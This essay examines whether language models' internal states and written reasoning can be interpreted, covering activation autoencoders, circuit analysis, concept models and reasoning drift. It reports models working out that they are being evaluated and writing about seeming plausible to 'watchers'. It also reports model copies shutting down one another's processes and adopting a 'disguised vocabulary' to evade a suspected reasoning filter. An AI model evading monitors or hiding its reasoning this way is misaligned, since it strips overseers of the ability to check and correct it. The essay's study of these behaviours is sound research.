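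fraction explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

A reconstructor that produced the average activation for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance of activations from their mean was 1 and the loss was 0.3, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even to be in English. The two networks could develop a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text while their scores went up. The team therefore added a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement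 learning then raised it, with an added penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable.

The team tested the finished descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact wording, though the sentences it relies on could still be false.

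### Editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should predictably change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the descriptions of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the descriptions. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations at the line break.

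When the edit was strong enough, Opus stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, or be spread over several tokens.

It's also possible that the edit only made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment makes that explanation less plausible. The instructions to Opus included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't add any numbers to the text. This supports the reading that the activation represented even numbers as rewarded. But the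 behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. In the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a text were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about specific details. False claims were often related to the text's actual subject. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

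Anthropic notes that a reader can catch these errors by checking the original text, but that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. Developers can search the passage for a Korean king mentioned in a description, but they have no text to search when the description mentions doubt about an answer. They mostly want the autoencoder for claims about the model's reasoning.

### Starting from false descriptions

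Another group tested how much the finished descriptions depend on the warm start. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, using Anthropic's published code and 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. They changed only Claude's warm-start text between experiments.

In the first experiment, every one of Claude's descriptions ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. In the second, Claude expressed a love of Carthage within the descriptions themselves. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9 per cent after 100 steps, 0.6 per cent after 200, and 0.2 per cent by the end of the run, when the name appeared only in phrases such as "Carthage College" that expressed no affection for the city. This probably happened because descriptions had a length limit,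 and words that don't vary with the activation waste space.

In the third experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. After training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new passages were true of the passages, with credit for partly true claims. They called the true claims plausible.

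| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false descriptions ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made it slightly more accurate and the normal one much less accurate.

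### Whether the two autoencoders are rival translations

These autoencoders seem similar to two of Quine's translation manuals, because they produce different English for the same activations and score almost equally on the measure used to train them. There are several reasons to doubt the comparison.

The two autoencoders agree about the part of the description that matters most. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word or fragment of the passage correctly, and both autoencoders learned to do the same. Earlier work had found that removing the final paragraph of a description, which deals with this last token, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs hardly affects it. An autoencoder trained on final paragraphs alone reached 0.67. So both autoencoders may succeed because they get the last token right, with the false material contributing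 little to either. If so, the two manuals aren't serious rivals, because they differ only in sentences that hardly affect the reconstruction.

The normal autoencoder is also a poor example of a correct manual, because more than 92 per cent of its claims were implausible. The experiment therefore compared a mostly inaccurate reading with an even less accurate one. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, though it explained less of the variance (0.61). This is further evidence that the score doesn't measure truth, but it doesn't show whether a false start would do as well in a large model with more training data.

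The two autoencoders' readings no longer fit equally well once we consider other evidence. One test passage came from a blog about strength training. The false-start autoencoder described it as a passage about a book, while the normal one described it as marketing for exercise equipment, which is at least partly right. Anyone can see which description is better by reading the passage. This differs from Quine's case, in which rival translations were supposed to fit all such evidence equally well.

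Claims about what a model is doing internally are harder to check, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some of them. They gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator that they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and the team found the same early answer with a separate method that traces how one part of the network influences another. In another case, an early version of Opus sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

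The false claims might still help the reconstructor. If descriptions of texts about crafts regularly mentioned Portuguese villages, the reconstructor could use "Portuguese villages" as a signal for crafts. The descriptions would then be false in English but systematically related to the facts, like sentences in one of Putnam's permuted languages. Someone who interpreted only the two networks might say that the sentences were true in the networks' own language. Researchers could test this by moving false claims from the description of one passage into the description of another. The reconstruction should get worse if the claims work as signals, but hardly suffer otherwise.

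Either way, a developer who reads the sentences as English will be misled. The reconstruction score can't prevent this because it doesn't reward natural or truthful contents. In the normal version, the warm start does much of what Lewis wanted naturalness to do, because it starts the search among descriptions that an English speaker would give. Lewis would say that such descriptions are better because of what the world is like. The experiment doesn't test that claim, but it shows that the score alone won't lead a network to such descriptions.

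### Rival readings of a small circuit

The autoencoder results might only show that researchers need better evidence. That is harder to argue for networks small enough for researchers to examine every part. Researchers often explain a network by finding a circuit, which Barez and colleagues treat as a graph of components that influence one another to produce some behaviour. Other explanations take a different form. In the 1990s, researchers sorted the activations of some networks into a few states and described each network as a machine that moves between them. Two explanations of different kinds can describe the same network and needn't conflict.

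Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for explanations that conflict. They kept the behaviour and the kind of explanation fixed, and asked whether only one explanation would then meet the field's usual standards. They call such an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics. In one example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

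There is more than one way to build this function from simpler steps. One is to compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then check that both are true. Another is to compute whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then check that one of these is true.

| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | Output |
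|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both recipes give the right output for every possible input, so researchers have to look at the network's intermediate steps to tell which one it follows. Suppose they suspect that one group of units stores "not both". They run the network on 0 and 1, where "not both" is 1, and record the group's activations. Then they run it on 1 and 1, where "not both" is 0, but substitute the recorded activations. If the network follows the first recipe and this group does store "not both", the output should change from 0 to 1. Researchers score a proposed explanation by the fraction of such replacements after which the network produces the output the recipe predicts, so a perfect score is 1.

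Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for "exclusive or" on the same network, and each got a perfect score in more than one place in the network. They also listed the parts of the network that could compute the function on their own, then looked for ways to interpret the units in each part. Many parts gave the right output for every input, and each of those parts had several interpretations that were consistent with all its activations.

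Some of these rival readings are probably harmless. If a unit is strongly active whenever at least one input is 1, a researcher can read strong activity as "yes" and say that the unit detects "at least one". She can also read strong activity as "no" and say that the unit detects "neither", provided she adjusts the next step to match. She would act the same way under either account. The two changes offset each other, much as they did when Putnam changed the names and the predicates together.

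Finding two algorithms for the same function in different parts of a network isn't clearly a case of indeterminacy. Networks often have more units than they need, so a network might compute the function both ways, as a person might both remember a sum and work it out. Both accounts would then describe something real. The definition that Méloux and colleagues use still counts them as conflicting, because each gives a different route from input to output.

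The cases closest to Quine's are those where one circuit has several interpretations that differ by more than a change of notation. Méloux and colleagues had every number in the network and had tried every relevant input, so more of the same evidence wouldn't have helped them choose. They discuss adopting stricter standards, which was still possible, and requiring explanations to pass several kinds of test. They also consider giving up on a single correct explanation and accepting any that lets people predict or control the network. Quine would have liked this last option, but a developer who wants to know whether a model was lying may need more than a successful prediction.

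### Two swapped labels

Developers might be able to avoid rival readings by deciding in advance what the parts of a network should mean. Concept bottleneck models are designed to do this. One network maps an input to concepts that people have named, and a second step uses only those concepts to reach a decision. For example, a bird classifier might first record wing colour and beak shape, then name the species.

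But a unit's label doesn't guarantee that the unit responds to what the label names. A driving system might have one unit labelled "red light" and another labelled "pedestrian", and brake if either is active. If the "red light" unit actually responded to pedestrians and the "pedestrian" unit to red lights, the system would still brake in exactly the same situations, because "A or B" is the same as "B or A". If its developers trained it only on when to brake, nothing in its training would favour the right labels. Training it on labelled pictures wouldn't help either if every picture showed both a red light and a pedestrian or neither.

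The swap would matter if an engineer later added a rule that let an ambulance pass a red light when no pedestrian was present. The ambulance would then stop at a red light on an empty road and drive towards a pedestrian when the light was green. But the engineer could have discovered the swap beforehand with a single picture of an empty road and a red light. The two readings are incompatible and both fit every decision the system makes, but this is only underdetermination, because the picture would show which reading is correct.

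*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) holds that predicting a model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient for understanding it. The model's concepts must also match its user's. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for this. It defines a concept as a set of descriptions together with the set of objects that fit them, where each set determines the other. A translation is sound if it keeps the set of objects the same. Translating "red" as the Latin *rubrum* passes because both words are true of the same things. Translating it as *unum*, "one", fails because some red things aren't the numeral 1.

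The result depends on which objects the researchers include. The paper illustrates its definition with a table of five objects in which "zero" and "even" are true of the same ones. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two words by testing only those five objects, but they could by adding a 2, which is even but not zero. In real applications, researchers can't include every possible object. Even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white picture has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. Quine's problem about "gavagai" would remain even with a complete list of cases.

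### Attaching concepts to pictures

Developers could also let people see what a concept responds to. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) points out that a unit labelled "has stripes" may depend on the background instead, and that users of an ordinary concept bottleneck model have no direct way to find out. The paper's models cut an image into parts and match each part to the most similar of a limited set of example pictures, called prototypes. Each part is then given the concept labels attached to its prototype.

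The prototypes and their labels form a table that anyone can inspect. If only two prototypes are labelled "red", the model classifies something as red if it looks enough like one of those two pictures. Halfway through training, the researchers replace each prototype with the closest matching part of a real training image, so that people can recognise it. They also recompute the model's internal version of each prototype from its picture, so that this version can't contain information the picture lacks.

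In the driving example, a user would see a photograph of a pedestrian labelled "red light" and could correct the label. Colamonaco and colleagues tested such corrections by training models on coloured handwritten digits with some wrong concept labels. Removing the prototypes with wrong labels raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled images from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent, and in a separate test relabelling them raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent. On harder images, the new models were somewhat less accurate than a standard concept bottleneck model, with 78.5 per cent accuracy compared with 81.3 per cent for attributes of celebrities' faces.

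The table makes the meaning of each concept explicit, as the researchers say it does, only if people know what counts as looking like a prototype. A picture of grey hair is also a picture of short hair in a certain light, and a neural network determines which similarities matter. Wittgenstein's diarist faced the same question when he tried to fix the meaning of "S" by concentrating on a single sensation. More prototypes help, because a user who sees grey hair in several styles can infer that the style doesn't matter, but they also give her more to check. It also isn't clear what picture would go beside "uncertain" or "prime".

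### Choosing the concepts before training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), at the company Guide Labs, try something similar with language in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights. They define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a card for people to read that gives a short label, a one-sentence description and some typical words. Before training, an automated system compiled more than 33,000 concepts and marked where they occurred in the training text. Training then encouraged each variable to match its card.

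Just before the model picks a token, the score of each possible token is a sum:

score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

This lets developers calculate exactly how the score will change if they alter one concept's contribution. In an ordinary model, they'd have to guess which activations to alter and then see what happened.

The arithmetic in an explanation can be exactly right while the labels on its variables are wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. The arithmetic correctly predicts the effect of changing the variable, but a reader who sees only "sports" gets an incomplete account of why. Madsen and colleagues therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, which concerns the variable's effects, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns its description. An explanation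 with two labels swapped would still be causally faithful, but it would no longer be semantically faithful.

Guide Labs needs to check the semantic part separately. It has studied whether people recognise the concepts, and it measures how much of each prediction goes through the named concepts rather than the remainder. The company says its model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

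Fixing the labels in advance reduces one kind of arbitrariness. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that two ordinary models with the same accuracy can give contradictory explanations for the same input. They also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point found different sets of features in the same model. Under the Guide Labs method, every training run uses the same list of concepts, which makes the explanations comparable but doesn't show that the list was the right one. The concept labels also began with another language model, which tagged 44 million pieces of text, so what the label "sports" stands for depends partly on how that model used the word. An externalist may be satisfied with this, because the tagging model learned the word from human text. Someone who doubts that any language model's words have determinate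 meanings will doubt that the tags do.

### Matching concepts by structure alone

All these methods rely on labels or descriptions from people or other models. Such labels and descriptions might be unnecessary if a concept's relations to other concepts were enough to identify it. Structuralists take a similar view of numbers, identifying 3 by its place in a series.

Rishi Jha and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2025 with a method called vec2vec. Many search engines use embedding models, which turn a whole passage of text into a single vector. Each model arranges its vectors differently, so a vector from one is useless in another. To translate between two models, researchers would normally run the same texts through both and compare the results. Vec2vec instead learns to translate in both directions using a collection of vectors from each model, made from different texts.

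The method adjusts its translations until they meet three requirements. A separate network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, a vector translated there and back should end up near where it started, and vectors that were close together should stay close together. For the best pair of models, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the vectors that the second model produced for the same texts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

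Vec2vec's results are evidence that different models arrange texts in similar ways, which would be hard to explain if each model had its own unrelated scheme of concepts. But the models all learned from human writing, so the shared arrangement may come from the writing. Vec2vec also matches whole passages rather than single concepts, and a passage's place among other passages may be much more distinctive than a concept's place among other concepts.

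Structure also can't distinguish between items in symmetrical positions. Suppose one system places "cold", "lukewarm" and "hot" at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and another places three unknown words at the same distances from one another. The middle word must be "lukewarm", but either outer word could be "hot", because reversing the line leaves every distance the same. Adding "ice" at 0 and "fire" at 4 doesn't settle which is which, because they swap places too. Adding "kettle" at 3.5 would settle it, if there were nothing at 0.5. The labels "red light" and "pedestrian" were interchangeable for the same reason, until a rule treated them differently.

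Some symmetries remain no matter how much structure of the same kind is added. Mathematicians use *i* for a square root of −1, but −*i* is also one. Exchanging *i* and −*i* throughout algebra keeps every true equation true. Two people could therefore agree on all of algebra, and nothing would show whether they used "*i*" for the same root.

Vec2vec's success suggests that arrangements of ordinary texts aren't very symmetrical, probably because people write much more about some things than about others. But even a perfect match between two models shows only that their concepts correspond, not what those concepts refer to in the world. If researchers already know what one model's vectors stand for, they can use the match to interpret the other. If they don't, Putnam's argument still applies, because permuting the referents of both models together would leave the match intact.

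### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis to explain why models should agree. They hypothesised that as neural networks improve, their representations of the world become more alike, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. They compared networks by checking whether items that one represented close together were also close together in another, and found that better language models tended to agree more with vision models.

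The Platonic representation hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same dog, and a network that learns enough about either should also learn about the dog. The hypothesis is about physical events and the statistics of the data they produce, so it is independent of mathematical Platonism, the view that numbers exist outside space and time.

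Fabian Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence in 2026, arguing that common measures of similarity tend to score larger networks higher even when the similarity is due to chance. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. They suggested the name "Aristotelian" for the weaker view that this result supports.

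Agreement about neighbours may still be enough to match many concepts. If "water" is next to "ice", "steam" and "river" in both systems, and no other word has similar neighbours, researchers can pick it out. This helps less with words that have nearly the same neighbours, such as "uncertain", "unsure" and "unfamiliar". Developers would most need to separate these words to interpret a model's reports about itself.

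### What would settle the point

Researchers could start with a model whose internal states they already know. They could train it to have two states, such as doubt about an answer and doubt about the user's honesty, that usually lead to the same replies but lead to different ones in a rare situation. They would then train several autoencoders to describe the model's activations, warm-starting some with accurate descriptions, some with false ones and some with descriptions that confuse the two states. Each autoencoder would have to pass checks against the text. The researchers would also use its descriptions to predict how changing the model's activations would affect its behavior, and record each prediction before making the change.

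If the autoencoders that passed all agreed on the planted state, whatever their starting point, the tests would have singled out the right reading, which the reconstruction score couldn't do. Developers would then have some reason to trust the same tests on a model whose states they hadn't planted. If an autoencoder passed every test but picked out the wrong state, the tests would be too weak. The choice between readings would then be underdetermined by the evidence but not indeterminate, because the researchers had planted the state and would know that there was a right answer.

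For an ordinary model, the best evidence of indeterminacy would be two readings that both still fit after people had tried hard to find a test that ruled one out. The readings would also have to disagree about something like whether the model had been uncertain, and not just express the same account in different notation. Quine would say he had predicted such a pair. Lewis would ask which reading was more natural, and if neither was, he would look for another constraint. Developers could safely use either reading to predict the model's behaviour, but if the model's report "I was uncertain" were true on only one of them, they would have no grounds for calling it true.

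## Whether words keep their ordinary meaning through training

Externalists hold that a model's "water" refers to water as long as the model still uses the word as the people it learned from did. Its use of the word may change during reinforcement learning, because developers often reward only the final answer, so the reasoning that leads to it doesn't have to be understandable to anyone.

People who depart from common usage usually find out, because they confuse others, as a cook would by calling the oven "the fridge". A model's chain of thought may have no listener to confuse. If the model starts writing "fridge" for "oven" there and the recipe still comes out right, it earns the same reward as before.

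### What the reward leaves open

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn this worry into mathematics. They compare supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts along with their working, with reinforcement learning that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. They define drift as

drift(π) = average over prompts x of D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

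P is the probability that people would write a particular piece of working and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the model gives a very low probability to text that people would often write.

They prove that supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below a fixed limit, while rewarding answers alone sets no limit, because the reasoning can change in any way that still leads to the right answer. They accept that this shows only what training permits, and that such drift might never occur in practice.

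Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could earn, and infer that developers must accept more drift to get more capable models. That inference is doubtful, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the working. If people get a hard question right 10 per cent of the time, a model that gets it right 99 per cent of the time has a drift of at least 3.8 (using natural logarithms), even if it explains itself in perfect English. At 99.9 per cent, the drift is at least 5.9. Sullivan and Koller argue that if the working stayed as people would write it, the model would mostly be giving right answers after wrong working, so the working must have changed its meaning. But the model could instead be writing correct working in ordinary words more often than people do.

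Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more informative. They trained separate versions of small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school maths problems, using supervised fine-tuning for some and reinforcement learning for others. To measure how well other models could follow the working, they cut each chain of thought short at ten points, hid the question, and asked three other models to guess the answer that the trained model had gone on to give. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy on the maths problems. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour.

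Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's written reasoning if they were trained with reinforcement learning. Each copy seems to have developed its own way of using words. If so, a glossary for one copy would be little help in understanding another.

These results come from one set of problems and from models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, far smaller than commercial ones. A failed guess also doesn't show that any word has changed its meaning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model's working can be coherent from line to line and still skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in. One of Sullivan and Koller's examples does concern reference. A Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog itself, a cost the problem didn't mention. The model might have come to use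 "the cost of the dog" to mean the grooming bill, but it may just have been muddled, since these Llama models solved only about 23 per cent of the problems after reinforcement learning.

### Watchers, scoreboards and aggregators

To find out whether a word's reference has changed, researchers have to follow the word through training. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in the company's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They compared checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different times) from reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before its safety training.

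Researchers tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in a model's reasoning on five test scenarios. Early checkpoints rarely used these words. Later ones used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario's story, such as whatever was monitoring or grading the model. In one scenario, the model plays a repeated game in which it can cooperate with another player or betray them. "Scoreboard" could mean the game's score, which is part of the story, or a grade the model expects for its own conduct.

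Researchers can find some odd words automatically by comparing how often they occur in a chain of thought and in ordinary web text. This works easily for words such as "disclaim" and "illusions", which o3 sometimes repeated in meaningless strings. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" look normal in a sentence, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice that their reference had changed. A developer is therefore more likely to overlook a change of reference than a passage of gibberish.

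Schoen and Nitishinskaya sorted the uses by whether they referred to something inside or outside the story, but they don't give the rule they used. They must have relied largely on context. For example, in one o3 transcript the model considers how to seem plausible to "watchers" who might run tests, which fits an overseer better than a character. Many cases will be less clear. For related measurements the researchers used an automated grader, and they attribute a few of its labels to errors over ambiguous text. Random errors wouldn't produce a rise from one checkpoint to the next. A biased grader might, if more mentions of oversight in the surrounding text made it more likely to label a passage as a reference to oversight.

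Even if every label is right, the words may not have changed meaning, contrary to what the researchers say. A new sailor will use "port" more often for the left side of a boat and less often for the drink, but English already had both senses. "Watchers" is an ordinary word for anyone who watches, so o3 may have kept its meaning and written more about being watched. "Aggregator" is a stronger candidate for a changed meaning, because English speakers wouldn't normally use it for a grading system unless the system combined several results. To keep the topic fixed, researchers could give an early and a late checkpoint the same description of a grading system and compare the words each uses for it.

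### What "Redwood" stands for

METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes worked out that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, the model they studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

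If a model calls METR's evaluation "a Redwood test", the statement is false if "Redwood" is still the name of the organisation, but true if the word has become a general term, as "hoover" has for vacuum cleaners. Lewis's version of charity doesn't clearly favour the general term, because a person with the same evidence as the model could hold the false belief. A model that has read about Redwood's work on deceptive AI might reasonably guess that Redwood was behind another test of deception.

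A better test would be to tell the model who ran the evaluation. If it then writes "so this isn't Redwood after all", it is treating the word as a name. If it writes about "METR's Redwood test", it is using the word as a general term. An externalist who agrees with Evans that a name's reference can shift unintentionally could accept the second result as evidence of a new reference. An externalist who thinks a model can't change a public name by itself would say that "Redwood" still refers to the organisation and that the model now misuses it.

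### Working that people can hardly read

A shift in the meaning of a single word is easy to miss, but some models write whole passages that are clearly not normal English. Anthropic tested two configurations of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and reported in their June 2026 system card that the reasoning text was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. It contains more jargon and clipped sentences, and a few passages are almost completely illegible.

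Anthropic also used older Claude models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In a few training environments, the model filled long stretches of its reasoning with invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis. It usually returned to a more normal style just before replying to a person or calling a tool (another program it can operate).

The card includes a sample in which the model seems to be planning moves in a card game similar to patience. A reader can work out parts of this sample, though it is hard to read. At successive steps, the model writes "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1", and then a list of three cards followed by "FULL". So the brackets probably list the cards in temporary storage, which has three spaces, and the number after them counts the spaces still free. The skull emoji more likely marks a plan that fails than a lack of room, because it often follows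 "FULL" but also follows a remark that the order of two moves is forced.

If this reading is right, the model's notation had a consistent use that strangers could discover, unlike the "S" in Wittgenstein's diary. Most of the vocabulary also kept its ordinary meaning. For example, "9♥" still stands for the nine of hearts.

The return to a normal style is encouraging for an externalist. People or tools outside the model still have to be able to use the words in its replies and tool calls, so "water" could keep its reference there even if it lost it in the model's written reasoning. But developers often read that reasoning to check whether a reply is honest. If the reasoning and the reply used the same word differently, developers could mistake an honest reply for a dishonest one, or the reverse.

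Anthropic reports one case in which models wrote that they were deliberately changing their vocabulary. Several copies of Mythos 5 were accidentally sharing a workspace while working on maths problems, and began to shut down one another's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a filter was searching their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". On Koch's account, a model's words keep their inherited reference unless there is something like a decision to use them differently. In these transcripts, the models wrote that they had made such a decision. Someone who denies that models have intentions will regard those statements as more text to explain.

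### Drift, shorthand or residue

Researchers disagree about what this strange text is. Some think its words are drifting from their public meanings because outcome rewards don't keep those meanings fixed, much as word meanings change in a community cut off for centuries. On this view, a new meaning need not be any more efficient than the old one.

Others compare it to the notes people write for themselves, which can be unreadable to anyone else even though the words keep their ordinary meanings. There is some evidence for this in DeepSeek V3.2, which abbreviates the names in a puzzle as it works. It shortens "Dog" to "Dg", even though a tokenizer can represent "Dog" as one token and needs two for "Dg". This makes more sense if the model is imitating people's hasty notes than if it is inventing a more compact language.

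A spelling mistake in another model's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. The model wrote the Chinese for "also don't know" with 到 as the last character instead of 道. Both are pronounced *dào*, so people who type Chinese by its sound often confuse them. The model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from text that people had typed this way.

On the third account, much of the text is left over from training and serves no purpose. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did on a successful attempt, including writing words that contributed nothing. When a user asked o3 to explain a string of odd words from its own reasoning, it began repeating them. At one point it wrote the same phrase 14 times in a row, and the later copies don't seem to have added anything.

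Each of these accounts may be right about different words. In transcripts from before o3's safety training, "Redwood" was already common but the long repetitions were far rarer, so the repetitions and the broader use of "Redwood" probably had different causes.

### Whether the text does any work

Sullivan and Koller cite work by Jose in which deleting strange text made models considerably worse, though deleting it should make little difference if the text is residue. In one test on difficult science questions, Jose cut off the reasoning of QwQ, an open-weight model, where it became illegible and made the model answer from what was left. The number of wrong answers rose by 36 per cent. But the cut also removed any clear sentences that came later and left the model less text in which to work. Something after that point was therefore useful, but it may not have been the illegible words.

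Jose also had QwQ answer each question 100 times and compared the legibility of its reasoning with whether its answer was right. The average correlation was 0.061, which is close to zero. If the strange text were a more powerful way to think, attempts that used it should have succeeded more often. This is compatible with the first result, because QwQ could depend on the strange text without reasoning better in it than in ordinary English. The two results together fit a drifted vocabulary or a shorthand that works about as well as English, but they also fit residue that has become useful in some way other than through its meaning.

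Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, found something like that last possibility. They trained models from scratch on problems paired with the steps a conventional program had taken to solve them, so that they could check every step formally. Models trained on entirely correct steps sometimes produced invalid steps and still reached the right solution. Models trained on steps that had nothing to do with the accompanying problem did about as well, and better on problems unlike those in training. Further reinforcement learning made the solutions more accurate without making the steps any more valid.

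Intermediate text can therefore help a model without describing how the model reached its answer, but this doesn't show that the text is meaningless. The invalid step "7 × 13 = 90", for example, is false only because of what its symbols mean. Studying models trained from scratch on a solver's steps also can't show whether a model that learned English has lost it, because these models never learned English. The corrupted examples do show that a gain in accuracy is poor evidence for any particular interpretation of the text that produced it.

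Some newer models write more plainly, which suggests that models can become more capable without producing strange text. People who have read many transcripts find o3's reasoning much odder than that of more capable models from several other companies. But Mythos 5 is harder to read than its predecessors, and Apollo Research found that 0.55 per cent of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5.

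A model's written reasoning may also be plain because the model was trained to write plainly. Sullivan and Koller point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English with Chinese until its developers added a penalty for doing so. The penalty made its reasoning more readable but its performance worse. A penalty like this acts on how the text looks, so a model could avoid it by writing flawless English and still use "water" for two different liquids.

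### How to decipher a drifted word

A developer who suspects that "aggregator" has acquired a new meaning in a model's reasoning could begin by collecting the word's uses, as Quine's linguist did. She would list what the model treats as true of the aggregator in each transcript, such as that it runs after the task ends or can't see the reasoning, and then look for something that fits nearly every entry.

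Next she could try paraphrasing the word partway through the reasoning. If "aggregator" now means the grading program, replacing it with "grading program" should leave what the model does next mostly unchanged, while replacing it with "news website" should disrupt it. Models may also do slightly worse when they continue from text they wouldn't have written, so she should paraphrase some ordinary words too, to measure that effect.

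Finally, she could delete the word or the passage around it and rerun the model from that point many times. The three accounts lead to different expectations.

| Test | Drifted word | Shorthand | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect its uses | A steady sense that isn't the English one | The English sense, in clipped form | No steady sense |
| Replace it with a paraphrase | Little change if the new sense is right | Little change if the expansion is right | Nothing to paraphrase |
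| Delete it | The answer often changes | The answer often changes | The answer rarely changes |

Deleting the passage is not a reliable test by itself, because residue may still help by giving the model more tokens over which to compute or by starting a useful habit of thought. The developer should therefore also replace the passage with neutral filler of the same length. If the model performs just as well with the filler, the words weren't contributing through their meaning.

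More than one paraphrase may work. "Human reviewers" and "the grading program" might both fit "watchers" if the model usually expects both. To distinguish them, a researcher would need a scenario in which the model learns that a program will score its work and that no person will ever see it. If the model then stops writing about watchers, the word probably stood for people.

### Causing a word to drift

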